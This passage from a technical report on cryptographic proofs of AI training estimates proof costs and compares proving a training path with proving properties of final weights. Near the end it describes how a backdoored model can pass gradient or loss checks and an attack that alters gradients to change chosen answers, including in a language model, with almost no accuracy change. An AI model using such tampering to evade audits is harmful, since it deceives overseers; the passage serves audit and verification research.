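Full training is harder because all the weights and moments change at every step. Liang and colleagues report that a commitment their proofs can open directly takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on one A100 GPU. If moments take as long as weights, committing the AdamW state of a 405-billion-weight model would take 42 to 48 GPU-hours. Doing this at a hundred segment boundaries would take under 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 21 million for the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. Boundary commitments therefore seem to add little compute, even in the form that proofs need, although this estimate extrapolates from models with at most 13 billion weights.

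Using an ordinary hash inside the proof would be a mistake. SHA-256 takes roughly 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes in a standard circuit, so hashing 4.86 terabytes would take about 1,900 trillion constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated 26 trillion for their sampled proof of an entire training step. Hash functions designed for proofs, such as Poseidon2, need far fewer constraints. The developer should therefore choose the commitment method before training. If the boundary records contain only SHA-256 roots, a later proof has to show that its own commitments contain the same data, which means computing SHA-256 inside the proof.

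Memory requirements also rule out some hardware. In Xia and colleagues' tests, proving a LoRA step on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is too much for a 40-gigabyte card. The proof finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

Checking a separate proof for every step is also slow. Liao and colleagues report verification times of two to four seconds, but Xia and colleagues measured 14–31% of the proving time. By their figures, proving takes about a thousand times as long as the ordinary step, so verification takes roughly 140 to 310 times as long. A verifier with access to the data and weights could rerun the training much faster. Recursive proofs avoid this problem. By the later figures, Kaizen's final proof takes 130 milliseconds to check.

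### Proving something about the finished model instead

A developer can avoid all this overhead by proving only a property of the final weights, rather than how training reached them. Such a proof doesn't need optimizer state, segment boundaries or a data cursor, and the time it takes doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

Tan and colleagues do this for models whose training problem has a single best solution, w\*. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which is a common way to keep weights small. With a convex loss, the penalty makes the gradient grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from w\*, where the gradient is zero. Therefore

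‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ

The prover doesn't need to know the optimal weights w\*. If λ is 0.5 and the gradient at the final weights has length 0.001, the model is within 0.002 of the optimum. The proof computes an upper and a lower bound for every intermediate value, so rounding can make the proved distance too large but never too small. The Boolean circuit was up to 246 times smaller than one for the entire training process, and the arithmetic circuit was up to 5 times smaller.

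This also stops the prover from picking a convenient seed, since every honest run has to end near the same point. Tan and colleagues point to research that recasts some neural networks, including certain transformers, as convex problems, but they tested only logistic regression and support vector machines. For an ordinary language model, a small gradient is weak evidence because the loss can have many flat points, and a model with a backdoor could be at one of them.

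The loss proof that Liang and colleagues propose works for language models because it proves a weaker claim. The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people or the loss on answers that refuse harmful requests. Proving time grows more slowly than model size. Across the models they studied, it increased by a factor of 8.3, from 16 to 131 seconds, while the number of weights increased by a factor of 104.

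Those times are for a single sequence of 512 tokens, which gives a noisy estimate of a model's loss. Averaging over 1,000 such sequences would take about 36 hours on one GPU for a model with 13 billion weights. Proving the path would still take much longer. At VeriLoRA's speed, 1,000 fine-tuning steps on a model of that size would take about nine days, including the commitments.

The auditor learns much less with this saving. A loss proof can't show which optimizer or data order the developer used, whether the training included undeclared text, or how much computation it took. The auditor can measure the loss on a particular document, and an unusually low value suggests that the model memorised it. But a normal value doesn't show that the developer left the document out.

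A good score doesn't rule out targeted tampering either. *OVIG* describes an attack that altered gradients during training to change an image classifier's answers on ten chosen examples. All ten changed, while the classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. When the same was done to a 4-billion-weight language model, its next-token accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points.
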